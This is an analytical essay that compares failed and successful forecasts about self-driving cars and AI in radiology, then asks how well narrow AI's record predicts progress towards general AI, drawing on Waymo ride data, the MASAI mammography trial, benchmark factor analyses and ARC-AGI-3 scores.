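| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| August 2016 | Ford: large numbers of cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing service | 2021 | Never launched; Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
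| October 2016 | Elon Musk: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
| November 2017 | GM: Cruise robotaxis in big cities | 2019 | Paid driverless rides in San Francisco from 2022; GM disbanded Cruise in 2024 |
| April 2019 | Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | 811 driverless cars with authorisation in Texas in October 2026 |
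| July 2025 | Musk: customers' own Teslas will drive unsupervised in some areas | End of 2025 | Now due in the second quarter of 2027, and only within Tesla's robotaxi network |
| October 2025 | Musk: 500 robotaxis in Austin | End of 2025 | A month later he cut the target to about 60 |
| 2025 | Waymo: service in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando | End of 2026 | All five open by September 2026 |

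The Texas figure comes from MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026), which counts 362 Model Ys and 449 Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. At the same earnings call, Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI software, said he saw a clear path to millions of vehicles "in the coming months" but gave no timetable.

Famous promises about self-driving cars are a biased sample of forecasts, as are famous promises about AGI. Brooks keeps a longer list of 20 predictions that car and technology executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true, even late, by his strict definition of self-driving.

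The promises were much further off on scale than on the date of the first service. The service Brin forecast took about eight years to arrive instead of five. Musk promised a million robotaxis, about 1,200 times the number Texas had authorised six years after they were due. Forecasts of when something will first exist and when it will be common can differ greatly in accuracy, even when the same person makes both.

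Waymo's promises have held up better. It opened in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, as it had said it would, and then in the five cities in the table. But its expansion target for 2026 was optimistic. Hong reports that when Waymo raised $16 billion in February, it said the money would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities that year. It was in six metropolitan areas at the time, and by the end of October it had reached 15 cities.

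### How many rides Waymo gives

Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 by March 2026. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* also describes this tenfold increase. The company doesn't regularly publish a national figure, so later totals are estimates, but in California the state's Public Utilities Commission collects data from every operator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the commission's figures for the third quarter of 2026.

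| Period | Rides a week | Area |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | United States |
| February 2026 | Over 400,000 | United States |
| March 2026 | Over 500,000 | United States |
| April 2026 | 330,000 | California |
| June 2026 | 315,000 | California |
| July and August 2026 | 288,000 | California |
| September 2026 | 357,000 | California |

*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gives the highest national estimate for the autumn, about 4 million rides a month, or 920,000 a week. Herger scales up from 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area, which has just under a third of Waymo's cars. That Bay Area figure looks wrong, because the regulator recorded only about 1.28 million rides a month in July and August for all of California, including Los Angeles, which has more than 900 of the cars.

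The same method works better with the regulator's total. By Herger's count, Waymo had at least 3,800 cars in September, a little over 2,100 of them in California. If cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California, 357,000 rides a week in the state would mean about 640,000 nationally. That is probably a little high, since services in new cities take time to attract riders. If California instead still had the two-thirds share of rides it had in the spring, the national total would be about 540,000. The best estimate for September is therefore between 540,000 and 640,000 rides a week.

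Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold in the 22 months to March, reaching 500,000. That is 3.32 doublings, or one every 6.6 months. Someone extrapolating that rate in March would have predicted about 940,000 rides a week six months later, roughly 50% to 75% above the best estimate of the actual number.

Part of the shortfall came from a pause in freeway service that nobody could have dated in advance. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May because they had been driving into construction zones, and let them back at the end of July. California rides fell over the summer and recovered in September, and Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with the pause. But he had also found growth slowing in the first quarter, before the pause. A curve drawn through only the first and last points would have missed these changes. California rides in September 2026 were 50% higher than a year earlier, a rate that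 doubles rides about every 20 months.

A straight line through the same two points gives about 620,000 rides a week in September, well inside the range. This doesn't make straight lines better in general. A sceptic who expected in May 2024 that Waymo would stay at 50,000 rides a week would have been wrong by a factor of more than ten, a much larger error than the optimist's. Forecasters should check whether growth is still exponential before extrapolating it, and allow for setbacks.

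### Accidents and remote help

Waymo's cars appear to be much safer than human drivers on average. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that, over 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles. This is 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but other data are also favourable. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but that crashes per mile were falling, according to the newspaper's analysis of federal data.

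The California filing for the third quarter of 2026 gives a fuller picture of the service:

- 4.08 million rides;
- 33.3 million miles, of which 47.9% had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter;
- 201 collisions, or 6.0 per million miles, counting any contact however minor;
- 161,824 stops for remote assistance, about four per 100 rides.

In remote assistance, a car stops and a staff member elsewhere looks at its camera images and tells it what to do. The staff member may confirm that a road is clear or choose where the car should go next, but doesn't steer or brake. Waymo also needs people at the car, and Brooks describes an app called Honk through which the company pays them around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

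The companies rarely disclosed how often their cars needed help. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that it was believed to happen every few miles, but the filing's figures average one stop every 206 miles. A car might get some kinds of help without stopping, which would make the true rate higher, but the gap between the two figures is large.

### Why it took so long

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Drivers must treat a dark junction as a four-way stop. Waymo had designed its cars to do the same, but they sometimes asked staff for confirmation before crossing. The company said, in a statement that Brooks quotes, that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a surge of requests created a backlog, and stationary cars blocked busy junctions. Waymo suspended the service and later updated the software so that cars would cross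 more decisively during a power cut.

Few drivers ever see the traffic lights go out across half a city, but a large fleet often encounters unusual situations because it drives so many miles. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in one quarter, which would take a person who drives 12,000 miles a year almost 2,800 years.

According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some passed school buses that had their stop arms out. In May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles after incidents in construction zones.

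Some of these situations are easy for people. A delivery lorry was outside Brooks's house on a steep San Francisco street, with a nine-foot load sticking out from its lift, when an empty Waymo car came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks stood in front of the car to make it back up, but it tried to pass twice more. He writes that any human driver would have understood what was happening and turned round. He infers that someone at Waymo eventually directed the car away.

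Karpathy calls the work of making a system more reliable the "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. In his experience, "every single nine is the same amount of work", so if a product needs five nines, an impressive demonstration at 90% represents only a fifth of the work. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years at the company.

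This is one engineer's rule of thumb, and he was unsure of the number even for Tesla. The rule is also about effort, so a company with more engineers or better tools might add nines faster. But Waymo's trouble on freeways fits the rule well. The company started carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, paused in May, made corrections and resumed in July. In November 2026, after Waymo had found the fault and recalled its fleet, three of its cars still drove into a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company then stopped driverless freeway service everywhere.

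Remote staff can cover for gaps in the software, which lets a company launch before its cars can handle everything. This works as long as the cars need help at different times. If each of 1,000 cars needs one minute of help a day, spread evenly, the total is less than 17 hours of work, which one person on duty at a time could do. If all 1,000 cars need that help within the same hour, the company needs 17 people at once. The power cut caused such a rush because every car ran the same software and met the same problem.

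Remote help also makes growth more expensive. The rate in California was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Unless that rate falls, Waymo will have to add staff as it adds miles, including miles with nobody in the car.

A robotaxi company needs permission for each place, and sometimes for each kind of road. In August 2026 the California commission approved Waymo's expansion across 18 counties. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways until it showed that it had corrected the faults. Federal rules also apply. The national road safety regulator, NHTSA, began auditing the Cybercab's safety certification on the day Tesla put the car into commercial service in Austin (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

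Regulation is a weaker explanation for the delay than it first appears, because the freeway ban followed repeated failures by the cars. Tesla has also grown slowly in Texas, even though it is authorised to run hundreds of driverless cars there. Elluswamy told analysts in October 2026 that the main obstacles to expansion were still technical, though they might become mostly regulatory in the first half of 2027, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). His account is more credible because a Tesla executive has an incentive to blame regulators.

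A robotaxi company has to buy, charge, clean and repair its cars, and because 47.9% of miles are driven empty, a car drives 1.9 miles for every mile with a passenger. Alphabet doesn't publish separate accounts for Waymo, but Hong reports that the division containing Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Tesla is relying on cheaper vehicles. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) gives the Cybercab's price as $29,990, plus a compulsory subscription of $299 a month.

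A shortage of cars doesn't explain the delay, because Waymo could have had far more if it had been ready to use them profitably. In 2018 it made deals with Jaguar and Chrysler for up to 82,000 vehicles in total, more than 20 times the size of its fleet in September 2026.

### Rodney Brooks's predictions

On 1 January 2018, before the executives' deadlines had passed, Brooks published his own dated predictions and committed to scoring them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given date. Many people thought him very pessimistic at the time. He now thinks his predictions have held up well and that he was, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

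The dispute over his record is about whether a car that gets remote help counts as driverless. The last column below shows how his main predictions about taxis would turn out if it does.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's scoring | If remote help is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Cruise's 2023 service did not count, because people were intervening | Roughly right; Waymo opened near Phoenix in October 2020 |
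| The same in ten major cities, using cars that also have drivers at other times | 2025 | Unlikely before 2050 | Right; Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, with dedicated cars |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Unlikely to happen sooner | Open; Waymo was in 15 in October 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in an area | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", but has people in the loop | Wrong by about eight years |
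| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village and Cambridgeport | 2035 | Open | Open |

Brooks argues that in 2018 everyone understood "self-driving" to mean that a car would need no human control once given a destination. Removing the driver was meant to save the cost of employing one, and remote staff bring some of that cost back. In January 2025 he added a scoring category, "hemming and hawing", for technology that seems to have arrived but depends on people the companies don't mention.

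Critics can reply that he reads his own criteria generously. In the 2032 prediction he described a "driverless" service and compared it to Uber, and neither phrase rules out remote advice. He introduced the new category seven years after making the predictions, when one of them looked wrong. Since 2021, SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines levels of vehicle automation, has distinguished remote assistance from remote driving, and it allows a highly automated car to receive assistance. The strict definition also helps him by protecting his own prediction and making every executive's promise a failure.

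The critics have the better case on this prediction. Suppose each remote stop takes ten minutes of staff time, probably an overestimate, and an average ride lasts 15 minutes. At four stops per 100 rides, remote staff would work 40 minutes on rides that would take a driver 25 hours, which is less than 3% of the time. Cleaners, tow trucks and depot staff add to the cost, but they don't do the driver's job. Brooks also complains that Waymo rarely drops him right at his door, which is a fairer reason not to count the service as equal to Uber.

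"No earlier than" predictions are also hard to get wrong. They fail only if something happens early, so a forecaster can reduce the risk of error by choosing a distant date such as 2100. Brooks deserves more credit because he chose dates close enough to be risky. Even with the 2032 prediction marked wrong, he judged the spread of robotaxis between cities far better than the executives did.

### What carries over to AGI

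The self-driving record is a strong reason to distrust any AGI date based on a demonstration. Six years passed between Karpathy's perfect ride and Waymo's first public service without drivers, and Waymo took another six to reach 15 cities. The causes of the delay were largely technical, so the record is relevant to forecasts of capability as well as deployment. However, the executives of 2017 all underestimated the same problem, so their forecasts count as only one case.

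How much of this applies to AGI depends on how reliable AGI has to be. A driving mistake can kill someone within seconds, and Waymo has about one crash with injuries every 1.5 million miles. The checkable version of Greg Brockman's forecast requires only 16 successes in 20 attempts at each task. A taxi that failed on one ride in five would never get a permit, but a model with that success rate could be useful for drafting reports or searching documents, where a person can reject a bad answer and ask again. Much of the work that delayed self-driving cars went into reliability that many AGI forecasts don't require.

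Retries help only when someone can easily spot the mistake. Karpathy thinks serious software has the same problem as driving, because a single security flaw can expose the personal data of millions of people. Payments and contracts have this problem too, since money can go to the wrong account and an error in a contract can go unnoticed for years. The self-driving record should carry much more weight in assessing a forecast that AI will do such jobs without supervision than in assessing a forecast that AI will pass a test of office tasks.

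Self-driving cars' slow spread from city to city is the part of their record least applicable to general AI. Waymo needs cars, depots and permits in each new place, while a company can release an improved language model to users in most countries on the same day. But a sudden release is also dangerous, because every copy has the same faults. Many Waymo cars stopped at San Francisco's dark traffic lights in December 2025, while human drivers didn't all stop because each decided separately. A fault in a model that does the accounts of thousands of firms could likewise appear in all of them at once.

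The argument over Brooks's scoring will probably recur with AGI. If a system does a week of office work and a person steps in four times, people will disagree about whether the system did the job. Brockman's restated forecast avoids the problem by ruling out human help during the task. A forecaster who wants to allow some help should say in advance how much.

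## Medical imaging: why the forecast about radiologists failed

Reading medical scans looked easier to automate than driving, because scans are already digital and reading them is largely pattern recognition. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now".

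### What Hinton predicted

*Is the Singularity Near*, an article on a website about MRI, gives a full version of Hinton's statement. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, and added that "it might be ten years". The five years ended in 2021, and the ten end in late 2026.

The economist Joshua Gans was in the room and recalls that none of the other speakers on stage objected. He found the argument compelling himself, but he now separates Hinton's prediction about the technology from his advice about training. The advice makes sense only if three claims are true:

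- AI reads scans at least as well as radiologists;
- hospitals use it to do that work;
- hospitals then need fewer radiologists.

Hinton stated only the claim about reading, the one within his expertise. The other two claims depend on how hospitals work and what patients and insurers will pay for.

In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He was blunter in a June interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), calling his forecast "a bad prediction". He said he had based his idea of the profession on a former student who didn't much like people and had taken a job that consisted entirely of interpreting scans. He still expects AI to do nearly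 all the scan reading eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky cases.

### How well AI reads scans

On some tests, AI caught up with radiologists almost at once. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since released models that beat radiologists on benchmarks for hundreds of diseases.

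But most of these models look for one finding in one type of image, such as lung nodules on a chest CT scan. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work with AI. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models, but only a minority of the scans done in American hospitals.

The models are also less accurate on data from hospitals other than those where they were trained, which may use different scanners or record information differently. Mousa reports that performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points. Developers often don't discover this before selling a product. Of the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital. Training sets also tend to leave out blurry images and ambiguous diagnoses, so models are trained on few hard cases. One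 radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

A tool from outside imaging shows how much a developer's test results can differ from independent ones. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021, covering 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't, where guessing would score 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%. At the alert level they studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising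 alerts for 18% of all patients.

Test results are an uncertain guide to how well even human radiologists perform at work. In a study that Mousa cites, 27 radiologists' performance on real mammograms had almost no correlation with their performance on a standard test set. So a model that outperforms radiologists on a test set may not outperform them in practice.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that AI can take over part of the image reading comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, according to Lund University, software marked suspicious findings for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it.

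ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI-supported screening cut the reading workload by 44% and found 29% more cancers. If standard screening takes two readings per woman, a 44% cut leaves about 1.1, so AI replaced most of the second readings, but a radiologist still read every mammogram.

The latest results, published in January 2026, concern interval cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define these as cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rates below come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and the accuracy figures come from epocrates'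 *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*.

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction due to AI. That is too strong. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates amount to roughly 82 cancers and 93 cancers, and chance could easily produce a difference of 11. The trial's purpose was to check that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse than two radiologists, and it passed that test.

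The figures also imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The AI group therefore had 1.4 more cancers found at screening per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Later screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers, and others might never have caused harm, so the 29% increase in detection overstates the likely benefit to patients. The AI group also had fewer aggressive and advanced interval cancers, which is more encouraging.

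MASAI therefore supports a version of Hinton's claim about reading, for one kind of scan and with a radiologist still involved. Some hospital leaders go much further. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026 that AI could already replace a great many radiologists, according to *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an AuntMinnie opinion piece that disagrees with him.

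David Lubarsky, the head of another New York hospital network, claimed more narrowly that AI correctly reads 99.97% of essentially negative scans in low-risk patients (Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, a blog post from a company that sells software to radiologists). Taken literally, this figure leaves out every patient with something wrong, so a program that called all scans normal would score 100% and miss every cancer.

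### How much hospitals use it

In September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publicly listed 1,614 AI devices, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Radiology accounted for 1,230 of the 1,614, or 76%, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026).

These totals show what companies may sell, but they are weak evidence of how widely the devices are used or whether they help patients. All but 61 of the devices reached the market by a route that requires the maker to show that a product is as safe and effective as an existing one, usually without a new clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for studies of every device the FDA had cleared by early December 2025, and found only three devices with studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death,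 illness or readmission to hospital.

Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of American radiologists use AI, and the AuntMinnie opinion piece gives roughly the same share for 2026. These figures include anyone who uses it at all, and the uses are mostly modest. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* lists deciding which scans to read first, improving image quality and helping to summarise reports. In a 2025 survey that Mousa cites, only 19% of respondents who had begun trying or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

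Hospitals very rarely let AI read scans without a doctor. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, is one of the few products the FDA allows to work alone. The FDA allows its use only in adults not already diagnosed with such damage, and it must reject poor-quality images and refer those patients to a specialist.

Regulation, insurance and payment rules all give hospitals reasons to keep a human reader. The FDA demands much stronger evidence for software that works alone, because a hidden fault could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed. Many malpractice insurers cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. A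 hospital that relied on AI alone would lose that income and take on the legal risk, even if the AI made fewer mistakes than a radiologist.

Payment rules can also spread a tool that doesn't help. In 1998 the FDA approved an earlier kind of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Medicare started paying for its use in 2001, and radiologists received $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

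Part of the problem was how doctors responded to the software. In a 2004 experiment described by Mousa, specialists who had the software's marks found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without the marks found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed, apparently because doctors took the absence of a mark as reassurance. A doctor working with an AI system therefore won't necessarily catch its mistakes.

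### Why hospitals still need radiologists

The claim that hospitals would need fewer radiologists was wrong. The table gives recent American figures, including the number of training places (Radiology Business, *Match Day 2026*, 2026).

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists | Up about 10% in ten years | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Advertised posts, May 2026 | 7,469, of which 1,470 had been open for over 60 days | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
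| Training places, 2026 | 1,478, up 5% in a year | Radiology Business |
| Average pay, 2025 | $571,000, up 9% in a year | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Caseload | Up 25% from 2018 to early 2025 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

The pay figure comes from a Medscape survey of only about 177 radiologists (Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*). A survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, found a smaller rise of 6.6% (AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* (2026)). Both increases suggest a shortage of radiologists. Radiology training often takes five or six years, so if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have ended in about 2022.

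There were more training places in 2026, but fewer people applied for them. A radiologist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez worries that talk of AI replacing radiologists discourages medical students, though the figures don't show why applications fell.

One common explanation for the growth is that reading scans is only part of the job. A 2012 study found that staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert in San Francisco, said in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the people predicting the end of his profession "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

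This explains why radiologists didn't disappear, but not why their numbers grew. If AI did all the reading and nothing else changed, each scan would take 36% less of a radiologist's time, so hospitals would need only 64% as many radiologists. Keeping them all employed would require about 56% more scans (1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56).

An increase of that size also happened in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year, yet the hospital laid none of them off. Doctors ordered more scans as results came back faster, and scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Hinton now gives elastic demand, meaning demand that rises strongly when cost falls, as a main reason for his error.

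Elastic demand is probably more useful for predicting the future than for explaining the past ten years. It protects jobs after a machine has made the work much cheaper, and AI has not yet taken over much of the reading of scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that AI has made some scans faster and cheaper to produce, but also that Americans have grown older and more of them have health insurance. Those two changes would have raised demand even without AI.

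The 36% figure doesn't apply to every radiologist. A reader of Mousa's article pointed out that many now work from home, reading images all day with almost no patient contact, much like Hinton's former student. If reading takes up 90% of their time, AI that did all of it would leave them a tenth of the work, and the number of scans would have to rise tenfold to make up for it. These radiologists have far more reason to worry than the average radiologist.

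### Jobs, tests and AGI forecasts

The growth in radiology jobs is weak evidence that AI doesn't work, though sceptics often cite it. Medicare would require a physician's final read even if AI never made a mistake, so hospitals would probably have kept hiring for some time whether or not AI worked. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can read scans as well as radiologists do, and would have expected continued hiring with 95% probability if it can't and 70% if it can. Seeing the hiring should lower their 50% to about 42%. Those probabilities are guesses, but similar ones would also produce a small change. The results from MASAI, or a test at an unfamiliar hospital, are much better evidence of what the systems can do.

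Gans thinks the jobs data should make us more confident that AI won't displace people elsewhere, since radiology looked like the profession most at risk and it survived. His argument is unconvincing because other workers don't have the same protection. Programmers, for example, don't need a licence, and no public insurer requires a person to write the final version of an app.

People who expect AGI soon can make the mistake of treating a high test score as proof that AI can do a job. CheXNet beat radiologists at one task on one set of images, but Hinton's advice would have required AI to handle thousands of other findings, in hospitals its developers had never seen. Similarly, passing a law exam doesn't show that a model can run a client's case.

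Radiologists' other duties are a weaker argument against AGI than against narrow AI. AGI could also advise a surgeon or choose the right scan, so it would threaten much more than the 36% of the job that consists of reading images. The loss of accuracy at new hospitals should worry a forecaster more. Greg Brockman's restated forecast requires success on nearly every kind of computer task, and a model that scored 95% in the laboratory but 20 percentage points lower on unfamiliar work would not meet that requirement.

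## Whether narrow AI is a fair comparison for today's models

Robotaxis and scan-reading software are narrow AI, so their record is relevant to AGI forecasts only as far as today's general-purpose models resemble them. Any case belongs to many groups of past cases, and each group can give a different base rate, which statisticians call the reference-class problem. A forecaster who groups GPT-6 Astra with chess programs and X-ray-reading software will expect it to be excellent at a few things and disappointing elsewhere, while one who groups it with earlier language models will expect its successors to improve at nearly everything. To choose sensibly between these groups, a forecaster needs to know why the earlier systems stayed narrow and whether the same reasons still apply.

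### Chess programs and expert systems

According to a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, early researchers overlooked that some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and that many brilliant people play mediocre chess when they treated chess as the core of human thought.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined roughly 200 million positions a second. It used chips IBM had designed for chess and scored each position with a formula that engineers and grandmasters had tuned by hand. This worked because chess has a few fixed rules, a fully visible board and an agreed definition of winning. Someone drafting a contract has no list of permitted moves and no certain way to tell how good the draft is. Fast search proved useful in some other games, but Deep Blue could play only chess.

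Expert systems were narrow for a different reason. Engineers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into "if this, then that" rules. R1, which configured customers' orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. But a rule about which cable fits which cabinet is no help in diagnosing an infection, so each new task needed its own rules, and companies got more out of expert systems by building more of them. By 1988 Digital Equipment had 40 in use, and DuPont had 100, which together saved about $10 million a year, or $100,000 each.

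A 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes described a "first-step fallacy", the assumption that success with a simple system is the first step towards a practical intelligent machine. Researchers who tried the next step usually found that the number of possibilities grew too fast for any computer to search. A second article, from 1984, noted that expert systems could not learn.

Some early doubters objected to these methods without ruling out machine intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus often wrote that a task was impossible for a "digital computer", but elsewhere in his report he made clear he meant one programmed with the techniques of his day. In 1961 Claude Shannon suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a machine in which no single component has a simple, easily described function. He was thinking of new hardware, but his description fits neural networks quite well.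 Today's language models are neural networks that learn from examples by adjusting billions of numbers. Since nobody writes their rules by hand, the failure of hand-written rules is weak evidence against them.

### One model, many tasks

Greg Brockman told an interviewer that speech, image generation and text are "all kind of one model" with small adjustments. According to R&D World, OpenAI pulled back from its video generator, Sora, because it relied on a separate line of technology and was very expensive. Gary Marcus rejects a single method for everything. He argues that the parts of the mind work in different ways, and favours systems that combine several methods.

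Skills that improve together are better evidence that a model is general than the number of tasks it can do, since a company could sell 40 expert systems in one package. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for this pattern with a technique that psychologists use on intelligence tests. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences between people. Of the 39 models in the paper, 19 had scores on all five main benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and science. One factor accounted for 90% of the differences between those 19 models.

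This figure probably overstates how general the models are, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size and reading scores are correlated among children aged five to fifteen because both rise with age. Comparing models from the same period is fairer, just as it would be fairer to compare children of the same age. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one factor accounted for 92% of the differences on four benchmarks. Among four models released from September 2024, after companies began training models to reason at length, one factor accounted for 64%.

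That may mean models are becoming more specialised, but four models are too few to show it. With four models, the largest factor always accounts for at least a third of the differences in scores. Krakauer also warns that the models learned from much the same text, which could make their scores rise together without any shared ability. An earlier study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac found that one factor accounted for 66% of the differences. They concluded that "achievement" was a better word than "intelligence" for what the benchmarks measure.

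The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes, uses this pattern to place models on one scale. It gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. A computer then chooses all these numbers together, so that the following formula comes as close as possible to the recorded scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the steepness is 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 140 and 27% on one of difficulty 160. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models have taken both. This is useful because old benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once most models score above 90%.

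The index is calculated on the assumption that a single ability underlies all the benchmark scores, so a rise in the index can't be evidence that AI is general. If a model is very good at mathematics but poor at handling long documents, the formula treats the difference as error. The index also omits any ability that its benchmarks don't test.

### Learning unfamiliar games

A high score shows little about generality if a company trained its model for that test. ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt to avoid this problem. It consists of simple puzzle games on a coloured grid, with no words, numbers or instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trial and error. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation paper that introduced the test, explains that 110 of the 135 games are private and that the foundation deliberately made them unlike the 25 public ones.

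The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. A typical person might not be able to complete them all.

To score each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the AI took, then squares the result. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the first is worth a fifteenth of the total.

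When the test came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. A model could get that score by completing only the first level of one game out of 13, as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next models did no better, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43%. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, and in July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

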